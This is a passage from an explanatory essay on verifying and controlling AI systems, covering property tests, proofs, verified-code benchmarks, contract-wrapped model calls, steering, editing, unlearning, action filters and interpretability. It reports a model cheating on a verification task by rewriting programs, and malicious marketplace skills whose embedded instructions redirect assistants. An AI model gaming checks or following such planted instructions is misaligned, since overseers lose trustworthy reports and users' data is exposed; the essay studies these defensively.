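The postcondition covers one input at a time, so it can't require different people to get different labels, which most users would want. "Jacob Bernoulli" and "Johann Bernoulli" both become "J. Bernoulli", so a list of mathematicians would have two identical entries. Adding the requirement would make the specification impossible to satisfy, because the postcondition already forces both outputs. Somebody has to decide which requirement to relax, because no test or proof can.

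A property test generates random inputs and checks each output against a general statement, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Suppose a generator produces names of one to four words, each length equally often, and the test checks that the output ends with the input's last word. The faulty version crashes on one-word names and gets three- and four-word names wrong. Each input therefore has a 3/4 chance of exposing the fault, and ten inputs would all miss it about once in a million runs. If the generator produced only two-word names, the faulty version would pass every time.

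If $n$ random tests all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

before so clean a record became a less than 5% chance. A thousand passes therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for inputs that come from the same generator.

*VisCurate* (Ishraq, Ishmam et al., 2026) uses tests of this kind to find duplicate functions in image-processing libraries. The system runs two functions on the same 177 images at a range of settings and judges the pair by the setting where their outputs differ most. This matters for functions such as Gaussian blur and box blur, whose outputs match when the blur is slight but differ when it is strong.

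In libraries with planted defects, the system found 51% of the pairs that were safe to merge and made no false merges. It also made no false merges on 69 pairs designed to look alike, though by the formula above its failure rate could still be about 4%. Published documentation grouped 17 pairs of real functions as equivalent, but running the functions confirmed only 10 of those pairs. Two methods that compared the structure of the source code also avoided false merges on the six original hard pairs, so running the code isn't the only safe approach, but comparing source code can miss functions that do the same job in different ways.

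The choice of images mattered more than their number. Testing on eight images from mixed classes prevented a false merge that testing on 64 images from one class allowed. When Ishraq and colleagues tried 31 images of unfamiliar kinds, such as medical and satellite images, one of the 74 merges the system had accepted in real libraries got a different label. Replay checks in ARC-AGI-3 have the same weakness, since they cover only situations the agent has already met. A malicious function could also match a harmless one on every test image while doing damage elsewhere. Reviewers can miss deliberate flaws even in readable code.

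A proof avoids the problem of choosing inputs because it covers all of them. Proofs about loops are difficult, though, since a loop can run any number of times. The verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts, remains true after every pass, and implies the desired result when the loop ends. Here is a Python version of an example from Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*:

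```python
# y starts with an arbitrary value
x = 1
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
assert y < 10
```

Their system first tries simple comparisons between the variables and constants. In their example, the verifier confirms that $x \ge 1$ always holds, but this isn't enough to prove anything about $y$. A language model then suggests that $y = 0$, and that either $x = 1$ or $x + y = 11$. The verifier rejects $y = 0$, because $y$ can start with any value, and confirms the other suggestion. When the loop ends, $x$ is at least 11, so $y$ is at most 0, which completes the proof.

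With this method, Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five models tested, solved 342 of 520 problems, up from 307 without it. Overflow made 21 of the problems impossible to prove. The symbolic hints don't account for the whole gain, because the full system also split the model's suggestions into parts and kept the parts it could prove. The strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, improved only from 428 to 431. That gain may be luck, because each result with the method is the best of three runs.

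A wrong guess from the model wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier checks every suggestion. An unreliable network is therefore well suited to writing proofs, provided that the statement it proves is the right one.

### Can language models write verified code?

A verified program consists of code, a specification and a proof (*AlgoVeri*, 2026). Models do much better when people supply the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write verified code from formal specifications. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code; and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. The number of problems also differed by language, so the languages may not account for the whole gap.

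*VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming competitions and tests each part separately, then all three together. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 97.5 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2 | 95.4 | 12.5 | 3.6 |

Writing the code is clearly not the obstacle. If success on each part were independent, multiplying the rates would give 7.7% for GPT-5.5 and 3.3% for Opus, close to the actual results. These proof rates are far below those Bursuc and colleagues reported a year earlier, but the problems are different, so the difference doesn't mean that models have got worse.

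A bad specification can look good after only a few tests. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications in Rocq, a language for formal proofs. About 61% passed the first test, but only 28% passed all of them. Gemini also checked the specifications, so some failures may be errors in its checking. Across the six models tested, the most common fault was invalid Rocq rather than a misunderstanding of the task. That is encouraging because software detects invalid Rocq immediately, while a valid specification of the wrong behaviour can go unnoticed.

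When a model writes its own specification, it can also pass verification by making the specification too weak. For `shorten`, "the output is not empty" is easy to prove but practically useless. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore counts a problem as solved only if the specification covers every requirement and the verifier accepts the code.

### Joining two components

Suppose component $A$ turns every input that satisfies condition $P$ into an output that satisfies $Q$, and component $B$ turns every input that satisfies $Q$ into an output that satisfies $R$. Then $A$ followed by $B$ turns every input that satisfies $P$ into an output that satisfies $R$:

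$$\frac{\{P\}\;A\;\{Q\} \qquad \{Q\}\;B\;\{R\}}{\{P\}\;A;\,B\;\{R\}}$$

The proof about $A$ establishes $Q$ for the value that $A$ passes to $B$, and $Q$ is the condition that the proof about $B$ requires. The rule assumes that both components finish running and affect each other only through that value.

For example, let $A$ be a function `remove_titles` that deletes words such as "Dr." from a name, and let $B$ be `shorten`. The conditions could be:

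- $P$: the input has at least one word that isn't a title
- $Q$: the text has at least one word
- $R$: the output has exactly two words

If someone enters only "Dr.", `remove_titles` returns empty text and `shorten` crashes. The rule still holds, because "Dr." fails $P$, but the system has to reject such inputs before they reach `remove_titles`.

These conditions also don't require the output to match the original name. A broken `remove_titles` that returned "Grace Hopper" for every input would satisfy $Q$, and the proof about the whole system would still be valid, because nothing in $R$ connects the output to the original name. To exclude this case, the specification of `remove_titles` would have to require that it keep all the other words in their original order. The programmer would then have to include this connection to the original name in the final condition. A proof about the whole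 system can therefore be valid without showing that the system does its main job.

### When a component works only most of the time

Now suppose $A$ is a language model that finds the sender's name in a letter, and $Q$ requires the text it passes on to contain that name. It meets $Q$ on 97% of letters. The proof about $B$ doesn't apply to the other 3%, even though the code of $B$ hasn't changed. If the model picks the recipient's name by mistake, `shorten` will turn it into a well-formed label for the wrong person.

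It is still possible to limit how often the whole system fails. Let $\delta_A$ be the probability that $A$ fails to meet $Q$, and let $\delta_B$ be the probability that $B$ fails when $A$ has met it. The system can fail only if $A$ fails, or if $A$ succeeds and $B$ then fails, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \delta_A + (1 - \delta_A)\,\delta_B \le \delta_A + \delta_B$$

If $B$ uses a second model to identify the surname and fails 2% of the time, the whole system fails on at most 5% of letters. The true rate may be lower because some failures of $A$ are harmless.

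The bound doesn't require failures to be independent, and it extends to any number of components by adding up their failure rates. The earlier worst case of 50% for ten steps with 95% success each came from the same sum. The bound soon becomes useless as a chain grows, since fifty components that each fail 2% of the time already have a bound of 100%.

The bigger practical problem is usually $\delta_B$, which has to describe the inputs that $A$ actually produces. Suppose the surname model fails on 1% of plain names and 40% of names with titles. If its test data comes from a staff directory where only 2.5% of names have titles, the measured failure rate is

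$$0.975 \times 0.01 + 0.025 \times 0.40 \approx 2\%$$

People often sign letters with their titles, and $A$ copies these along with the name. If 30% of its outputs have titles, the surname model's failure rate becomes

$$0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.40 \approx 12.7\%$$

The bound for the whole system is now 15.7% instead of 5%, although neither model has changed and the 2% measurement was accurate. The remedy is to test $B$ on real outputs from $A$, and to repeat this whenever someone retrains or replaces $A$. In this case, putting `remove_titles` between the two models would probably help more than either test.

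### Replacing a probability with a guarantee

It would be better to prove that the network always meets its condition, but this is seldom possible. According to Chaudhuri, methods for proving things about neural networks have worked only for fairly small ones. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid the problem by surrounding each call to a model with ordinary code:

1. The model produces an output.
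2. Code checks the output against a contract, which lists the conditions it must meet. If it passes, the program uses it.
3. If it fails, the model learns which conditions failed and tries again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, a fallback function without any neural part supplies the output. A verifier has already proved that the fallback meets the contract.

The output therefore meets the contract whatever the model's weights are, so further training can't break the guarantee. The composition rule can use such contracts directly. A language model writes the contracts, the fallbacks and a program that uses them, and Dafny's verifier checks that the whole program meets the user's overall requirement. Once the program passes, the system trains the models inside it if their weights are available.

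One task was to add annotations, such as loop invariants, to a Dafny program so that the verifier would accept it. A model can cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to verify. On the HumanEvalDafny set of programs, 8.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs broke the rules when it worked without safeguards. The contract in SEVerA requires the output to match the original program except for the annotations. The fallback returns the program unchanged, which always satisfies the contract but would solve only 5.1% of HumanEvalDafny if used for every program. It would solve 29.3% of DafnyBench, a larger set, because more of those programs already pass the verifier.

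Banerjee and colleagues also ran tests on simulated customer service tasks, where the model calls tools to change bookings or issue refunds. Each call must comply with company policy. The table compares the full system with a version that didn't have to meet the formal requirements.

| Task | Success without requirements | Violations without requirements | Success with requirements | Fallback used |
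|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Retail service | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline service | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

The full system had no violations on any task and succeeded more often. Banerjee and colleagues argue that ruling out shortcuts pushes the search towards better programs. The evidence for this is reasonably good on DafnyBench, which has about 700 test programs, but weak on the airline task, where the gain was three conversations out of only 38.

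A system can also comply with a policy and still fail at its task. In the airline test, every tool call complied with the policy, but nearly half the customers didn't get what they had asked for. Requiring a guarantee can also leave the user without an answer. In another task, fitting formulas to noisy data, the system found no program it could verify in 2 of 35 cases.

The proofs assume that the contracts for the library functions are correct and that Dafny's translation of the program into Python is faithful. If the function that checks refunds misreads the policy, the system will issue improper refunds even though the proof is still valid.

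The method works only for conditions that code can check. Code can check that a name occurs in a letter, and a fallback could return the letter's last line if the check fails. But no simple function can check that the name is the sender's, because that would require solving the original problem. That part of the condition still holds only with some probability, which somebody has to measure.

### Can a proof cover the outside world?

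*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems' effects on the world. It calls for three things before anyone relies on a system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often an unacceptable outcome occurs.

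Critics object that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. Suppose engineers prove that a robot arm will never hit anyone, using a model in which people move at no more than two metres per second. The proof doesn't cover a child who runs towards the arm. The bound for two components also works here, with the model's accuracy in place of the first component:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{model wrong}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right})$$

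If the proof limits the second term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the bound on harm is still about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. The first term, the chance that the model is wrong, has to be estimated from observation and judgement, and the proof does not reduce that uncertainty.

Defenders can reply that the model needn't be exact if it is cautious enough. The engineers could prove safety for people moving at any speed up to ten metres per second, which would cover the running child. The arm would then have to stop whenever someone was within several metres, so it would get less work done. The more possibilities the model includes, the fewer useful actions the system can prove safe.

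The engineers could also check the assumption while the arm is running, and stop the arm as soon as a sensor detects someone moving too fast. This works for assumptions that sensors can check in time. If the arm needed half a second to stop and the child reached it sooner, the check wouldn't help, so the proof also has to include the stopping time.

A more general defence of proofs is that tests also depend on assumptions about the world. Engineers who test the arm with adults walking past it have made much the same assumption about speed, probably without writing it down. To prove the arm safe, they would have to state that assumption, and someone else could then notice that it leaves out running children. This is a good argument for not relying on tests alone, though the stated assumption may still be false.

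The objection is therefore much stronger in some areas than in others. For a program that rearranges text, the "world" is mostly the programming language, which has precise written rules. For a robot arm in a fenced area, engineers can measure most of what matters. For a chatbot that gives advice about health or money, nobody has an accurate enough model of what people will do with the advice to support a proof, and nobody has a formal definition of harm that most people would accept.

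## What can an operator change or forbid in each kind of system?

Few systems come with a proof that they will behave well, so whoever runs one needs ways to correct it, restrict it and undo mistakes. Suppose two offices each have an assistant that addresses letters and sends emails. In the first office it is a language model, fine-tuned on the office's own files. In the second it is a program built from a library of skill functions. Both operators want the same four things:

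- surnames in capitals on address labels
- an assistant that can no longer supply staff members' home addresses
- no emails to anyone outside the office
- a way back to last week's version

### Correcting one behaviour

The second operator could edit `last_word` to return its result in capitals. Labels would then read "G. HOPPER", but a payroll function that uses `last_word` to match names would search for "HOPPER" among records spelled "Hopper" and find no match. To catch such side effects, the operator can run everything that calls `last_word` before and after the edit and compare the outputs. This would reveal the payroll problem, which the operator could fix by writing a separate function for labels.

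The first operator can add "Print surnames in capitals on labels" to the model's instructions. This takes little effort and is easy to undo, but the model may not always follow the instruction, so the operator has to test how often it does. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes two other ways to change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on examples of the behaviour the operator wants. Activation steering changes the intermediate values while the model runs, without changing the weights.

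To steer a model, researchers usually record its activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show the opposite. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the two averages at some layer, they subtract one from the other to get a direction $v$ and add it to the activations:

$$v = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ steers harder, and a negative one pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

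*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer ordinary requests while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

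| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2-billion model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains a single steering direction | 0.543 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

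A sparse autoencoder splits activations into labelled features, much as circuit tracing does. Prompting's lead came from the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. The two methods tied at 0.71 on the smaller model. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the request.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from sparse autoencoders by using tagged forum posts to label the features and tuning the strength of each one. The autoencoders scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen say prompting has an advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage". *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also concludes that prompting remains competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes beats them, when text quality is taken into account.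 These results don't show that instructions are good at keeping content out of a model's output, because the *AxBench* task only tested adding it.

Steering one behaviour usually changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the effect was a shift between elaborate and terse answers, but about half of the significant side effects remained after the researchers allowed for that shift.

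The side effects are also hard to predict. Steering one Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A forecast based on how the unsteered model processes a direction did better. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged.

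In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested how hard an operator can steer a model before it gets worse at other things. The tests covered four models and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, for 56 combinations in all. For each combination, Raj chose the strongest useful setting that kept the loss on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks within a limit, then tested that setting on new questions.

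| Allowed loss in accuracy | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A setting passed only if the data made a loss above the limit unlikely, so some failures at the 1-point limit may be due to too few questions rather than real damage. More worryingly, accuracy on school mathematics, which the limit didn't cover, fell by an average of 10.24 points with the 3-point settings. With only 64 questions, though, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. An operator who checks only three abilities can at best protect those three, and may miss losses in others.

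When the mistake is a wrong fact, researchers can also edit the weights that seem to store it. Suppose Grace has replaced Ada as the office's director. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, judge such an edit by four standards:

- reliability: the model answers the edited question correctly
- generalization: it also does so when the question is reworded
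- locality: answers to unrelated questions stay the same
- portability: the model draws the right conclusions, such as whose name belongs under the director's letters

They found that weight edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A much simpler method, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the input, did better in every condition they tested. Their explanation is that a model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves the activations by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the change relative to the normal signal there is

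$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k$ measures how much the activations vary in that direction. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest $\sigma_k$ is about 75 million times the smallest, so a change that is negligible in one direction can swamp the signal in another. Ren and colleagues don't claim that the weak directions carry anything important, so the formula shows where a model is fragile without proving that this fragility causes the damage.

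Tests can also make editing look better than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used leading methods to correct Llama 2 7B on questions it had got wrong, then tested the edited models with an ordinary question-answering benchmark. On average, the edited models answered only 38.5% of those questions correctly. Barez proposes software that would try several kinds of intervention in parallel, predict their side effects and verify the result. Evidence from Ren and colleagues suggests that the best choice will often be to leave the weights alone and keep the new fact in a text file, which the operator can also read and correct.

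### Removing one ability

The first operator's model learned staff addresses from the office's files. Unlearning tries to remove such knowledge without retraining from scratch. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most methods fine-tune the model on the material it should forget. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so the right answers become less probable. The operator then has to check that the model no longer gives the addresses and still does everything else.

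*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) edits a model's weights to remove memorised text. It then tests for damage in other contexts that need the same words, on random text and on general benchmarks. It also applies 100 edits in a row without restoring the weights between them, because damage that is invisible after one edit may accumulate.

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten material and found that those treated with three common methods, including gradient ascent, recovered it rapidly. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining without the material. Any model can learn material it is fine-tuned on, so unlearning should be judged by how quickly the model recovers the material compared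 with a retrained model.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites work in which forgotten knowledge came back after fine-tuning on seemingly harmless, unrelated data, so the model is unlikely to have relearned it from that data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) treats recovery after modest extra training as a sign that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. An operator who relies on unlearning therefore has to retest the model after every later round of training.

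The second operator deletes the function `find_home_address`. That code is certainly gone, and any function that called it now fails, so the operator has to repair or remove the callers too. Whether the ability is gone depends on the rest of the system:

- The library may contain another function that does the same job under a different name.
- If the assistant can write code and still has access to the staff database, it can write a new lookup function in seconds.
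- If another skill sends questions to a general language model, that model may know the address or be able to search for it.

Withdrawing access to the database deals with the first two cases, because every lookup function needs the data, no matter who or what wrote the function. It doesn't help if the model has memorised the addresses, which leaves its operator in the same position as the first operator.

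### Forbidding a class of actions

The first operator can instruct the model never to email outsiders or train it to refuse. Both measures make such emails less likely. The operator can measure how much less likely by testing many requests, including ones designed to get round the rule, but these tests can't guarantee that the model will refuse the next request. Steering is an even less dependable way to get refusals. When Raj steered models towards refusing and let them write freely, the average refusal score fell slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51 out of 4, although the same settings had been chosen because they worked on multiple-choice questions. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals intact.

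An operator has firmer control over what happens outside the model. Neither assistant can send an email except through a mail program, and the operator can restrict that program's permissions so that it delivers only within the office. Another option is a filter, ordinary code that inspects each action before it happens:

```python
def allowed(action):
    if action.kind == "send_email":
        return action.recipient in STAFF
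    return True
```

A filter on actions works just as well around a language model as around a library of skills. If every action has to pass through a filter that forbids emails to outsiders, no wording of a request can make it approve one. Because the filter is a short function, a proof can cover all of it.

The last line approves every other kind of action, so the assistant could still upload a letter to a public website. If the operator changes `True` to `False`, the assistant can only email staff until somebody permits other actions. This is safer, but it blocks useful actions that nobody thought to permit.

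The filter also checks each action separately. If the assistant is allowed to read the salary file and to email all staff, it can email the salaries to all staff. To prevent this, the filter would have to track where the contents of each email came from.

Some prohibitions depend on what an email means. Code can compare a recipient with a list, just as the checkers in *AutoHarness* could test a chess move, but it can't reliably recognise a confidential remark. The operator would need another model to classify the emails, and the filter would be only as accurate as that model. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 emails a day, four of which are confidential, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. The filter would miss a confidential email about every five days and stop about 20 harmless ones each day. A stricter setting would miss fewer confidential emails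 but stop more harmless ones.

A skill library also lets the operator limit when a skill may run. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a procedure with a condition on when it may run, a stopping condition and an interface for calling it. The operator could, for example, allow the address lookup only for payroll requests. This is a real restriction if code checks the condition, but it is closer to an instruction if a language model judges whether a request concerns payroll.

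### Returning to an earlier version

The operator of either assistant can return to last week's version exactly if they kept a copy. For the neural few-shot learner, they reload the old weights and instructions, and for the modular program-based system, they restore the old code. Neither operator can recall an email that the assistant has already sent. If either assistant relies on a model that another company hosts, restoring local files won't bring back an older version of that model.

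Undoing one change while keeping the others is harder in a neural system than in a program. In a program, the operator can usually reverse an earlier edit and keep later ones, unless the later code relies on it. This requires a record of the changes, and Li observes that many skill libraries rarely keep versions. An agent that rewrites its own library needs such a record even more, because no person remembers what it changed.

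Some changes to a neural model are just as easy to reverse. The operator can delete an instruction, set $\alpha$ to zero to stop steering, or unplug a LoRA adapter that was never merged into the weights. Edits written into the same weights are much harder to separate. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how to remove harmful edits from a model while keeping useful ones when the original model is unavailable. On GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, an existing method that removes all edits at once left only 21% agreement with the edited model on the facts that should have stayed. Selective reversal raised this to 74%, so about a quarter of those answers still changed.

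An edited model can return to its old behaviour while almost all of the edit remains in its weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote steering directions into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way. The steered behaviour could disappear even though fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. Tests of that one behaviour wouldn't reveal what else the remaining edit might affect.

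### Skills written by strangers

Because skills are separate parts, people can share them, and an operator can quickly install one written by a stranger. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which Jiang and colleagues describe, nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords for online services, cryptocurrency wallets and browser logins. The chance that any one skill is malicious depends on that number and on the total number of skills in the marketplace, while the harm depends on how often people installed the malicious ones.

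Besides code, many skills contain written instructions for a language model. Li cites ClawSafety, a study which found that an assistant with broad access may highly trust these files, so a harmful instruction in one can redirect it. Scanning the code won't catch such an instruction, and isolating the code in a restricted environment won't stop it if the assistant itself can read private files and send messages. It is safest to treat an unknown skill's text as untrusted too, and to limit what the assistant may do while using the skill.

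Operators can record where each skill came from, give unfamiliar skills fewer permissions and review every update. Downloaded model weights can also carry harmful changes, and nobody can read them line by line. Third-party skills are easier to inspect, as long as the library stays small enough to read.

### Does the control come from modularity or narrowness?

A small neural network that reads handwritten digits can output only the ten digits, so it can't email an outsider, even though nobody can follow its weights. By contrast, if an agent has a thousand separate functions, an internet connection and permission to run any code, its operator can correct, delete or restore any function but can't list everything the agent is unable to do.

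Because the agent is modular, its operator can see where to make a correction, which callers it affects and how to reverse it without losing later work. An unmerged LoRA adapter offers some of the same benefits because the operator can remove it cleanly, even though its weights are as unreadable as any others.

The digit reader is safe because it is narrow. Deleting a function removes an ability only if nothing left in the system can do the same job, and a filter can cover every action only if there are few enough kinds of action to list. Permissions can make a broad system narrower, whether it consists of functions or of one large model. An operator who mainly wants to ensure that the assistant never does certain things will therefore gain more by restricting a language model's access than by rewriting its abilities as functions with the same access.

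## How much accuracy is lost as a system is made more readable?

Limiting an assistant's permissions doesn't make it easier to understand. An operator who wants a readable system may have to accept a less accurate one. The cleanest way to measure that loss is to make one system more readable in steps, measuring its accuracy at each step.

### A price on complexity

Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, did this with NEAR, the synthesizer that fills the gaps in half-written programs with small neural networks. Its programs use tracking data to label what animals or basketball players are doing. Each program has an architecture $\alpha$, which is the code itself, and parameters $\theta$, which are numbers it learns from the data. Each grammar rule that goes into the code has a cost, and $s(\alpha)$ is the total. If $\zeta$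 is the prediction error, NEAR looks for

$$(\alpha^*, \theta^*) = \arg\min_{\alpha,\,\theta}\; \lambda\, s(\alpha) + \zeta(\alpha, \theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Suppose an extra condition adds 0.01 to $s$ and lowers the error by 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$ the added penalty is 0.01, so the condition is worth including, but with $\lambda = 8$ the penalty is 0.08, which is more than the reduction in error, so NEAR leaves the condition out.

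One task is to find the video frames in which one mouse sniffs another. The score is F1, which combines the share of reported sniffs that are real with the share of real sniffs that are reported. If sniffing is rare, a program that never reports a sniff can be right on most frames, but its F1 is zero.

With $\lambda = 8$, NEAR produced a program of depth 2 with an F1 of 0.22. The program averages the positions of the mice over the last ten frames and classifies the behavior as a sniff when the intruder mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. With $\lambda = 1$, NEAR produced a program of depth 8, which also starts with position, then uses speed if the mice are close together and moving slowly, and the distance between them otherwise. Its F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.48 for a recurrent neural network.

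Replacing the network with the longer program lowered the score by 0.02, and shortening the program lowered it by another 0.24. The short program's one advantage is that anyone who reads it can see it has learned where in the cage mice tend to sniff, and nothing about sniffing itself. Shah and colleagues say the longer program is harder to interpret, but they measured readability only by structural cost, so nobody knows how much easier people would find the short one. On a task with fruit flies, the best programs were already fairly shallow, and raising $\lambda$ changed little.

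NEAR's search method makes these figures more informative. The neural networks that fill the gaps in an unfinished program should do at least as well as any code that could replace them. NEAR can therefore drop an unfinished program when its estimated cost is already higher than that of a finished one. If the estimates never overstate the cost by more than $\epsilon$, the final program's total cost is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible in that language. Two versions of the search averaged 0.37 and 0.45 on sniffing, so the guarantee seems fairly loose.

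### Is the loss necessary?

Rudin argues that making a system more readable doesn't reduce its accuracy, at least on noisy structured data, where each variable has a clear meaning, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so much of the extra detail that a complex model fits is chance variation that won't recur in new patients.

NEAR's tasks are a reasonable test. The data consist of positions, speeds and distances, and experts labelled the mouse behaviour by hand, which probably adds some noise to the labels. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. Enumeration uses the same language as NEAR and tries programs in order of complexity. The NEAR column shows the better result from its two search methods.

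| Task | Enumeration | NEAR | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice sniffing | 0.221 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| Mice doing nothing of interest | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Actions of fruit flies | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| Which player has the basketball | 0.857 | 0.918 | 0.950 |

Better search closed 87% of the gap in detecting sniffing and about two-thirds of the gap in basketball. With enumeration alone, readable programs would have looked hopeless at detecting sniffing, which supports Rudin's complaint that people blame simple models for the failings of the algorithms that search for them. One of the basketball programs is also easy to understand, since it appears to compute the distance between each player and the ball.

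The network still scored higher in all four comparisons, and on fruit flies the program remained 0.07 behind. The network was also small by current standards, so a better one might have widened the lead. Rudin could answer that NEAR's language is limited, with only linear functions in its library, and that a better readable program may exist outside it. That is possible, but it also means that no failed search can refute her, so her claim is most useful as a reason to keep looking before accepting a loss of accuracy. The readable model in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* also came close to the opaque model it was compared with, which suggests that on structured data the remaining loss is often small enough to accept.

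### Networks with most of their connections removed

The argument about noise offers little help with text, where Rudin grants that enormous networks dominate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the networks easier to read. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, and after every training step kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually increased the number of zeros until the sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person might be able to follow.

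Researchers measured readability using 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values and counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

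The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. This works on short lists, but the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, while two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting failures on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit is much better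 evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram.

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, probably because there were more possible connections to choose from. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues say this rules out building readable frontier models this way. They would rather make readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in larger ones.

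Researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task worked less well.

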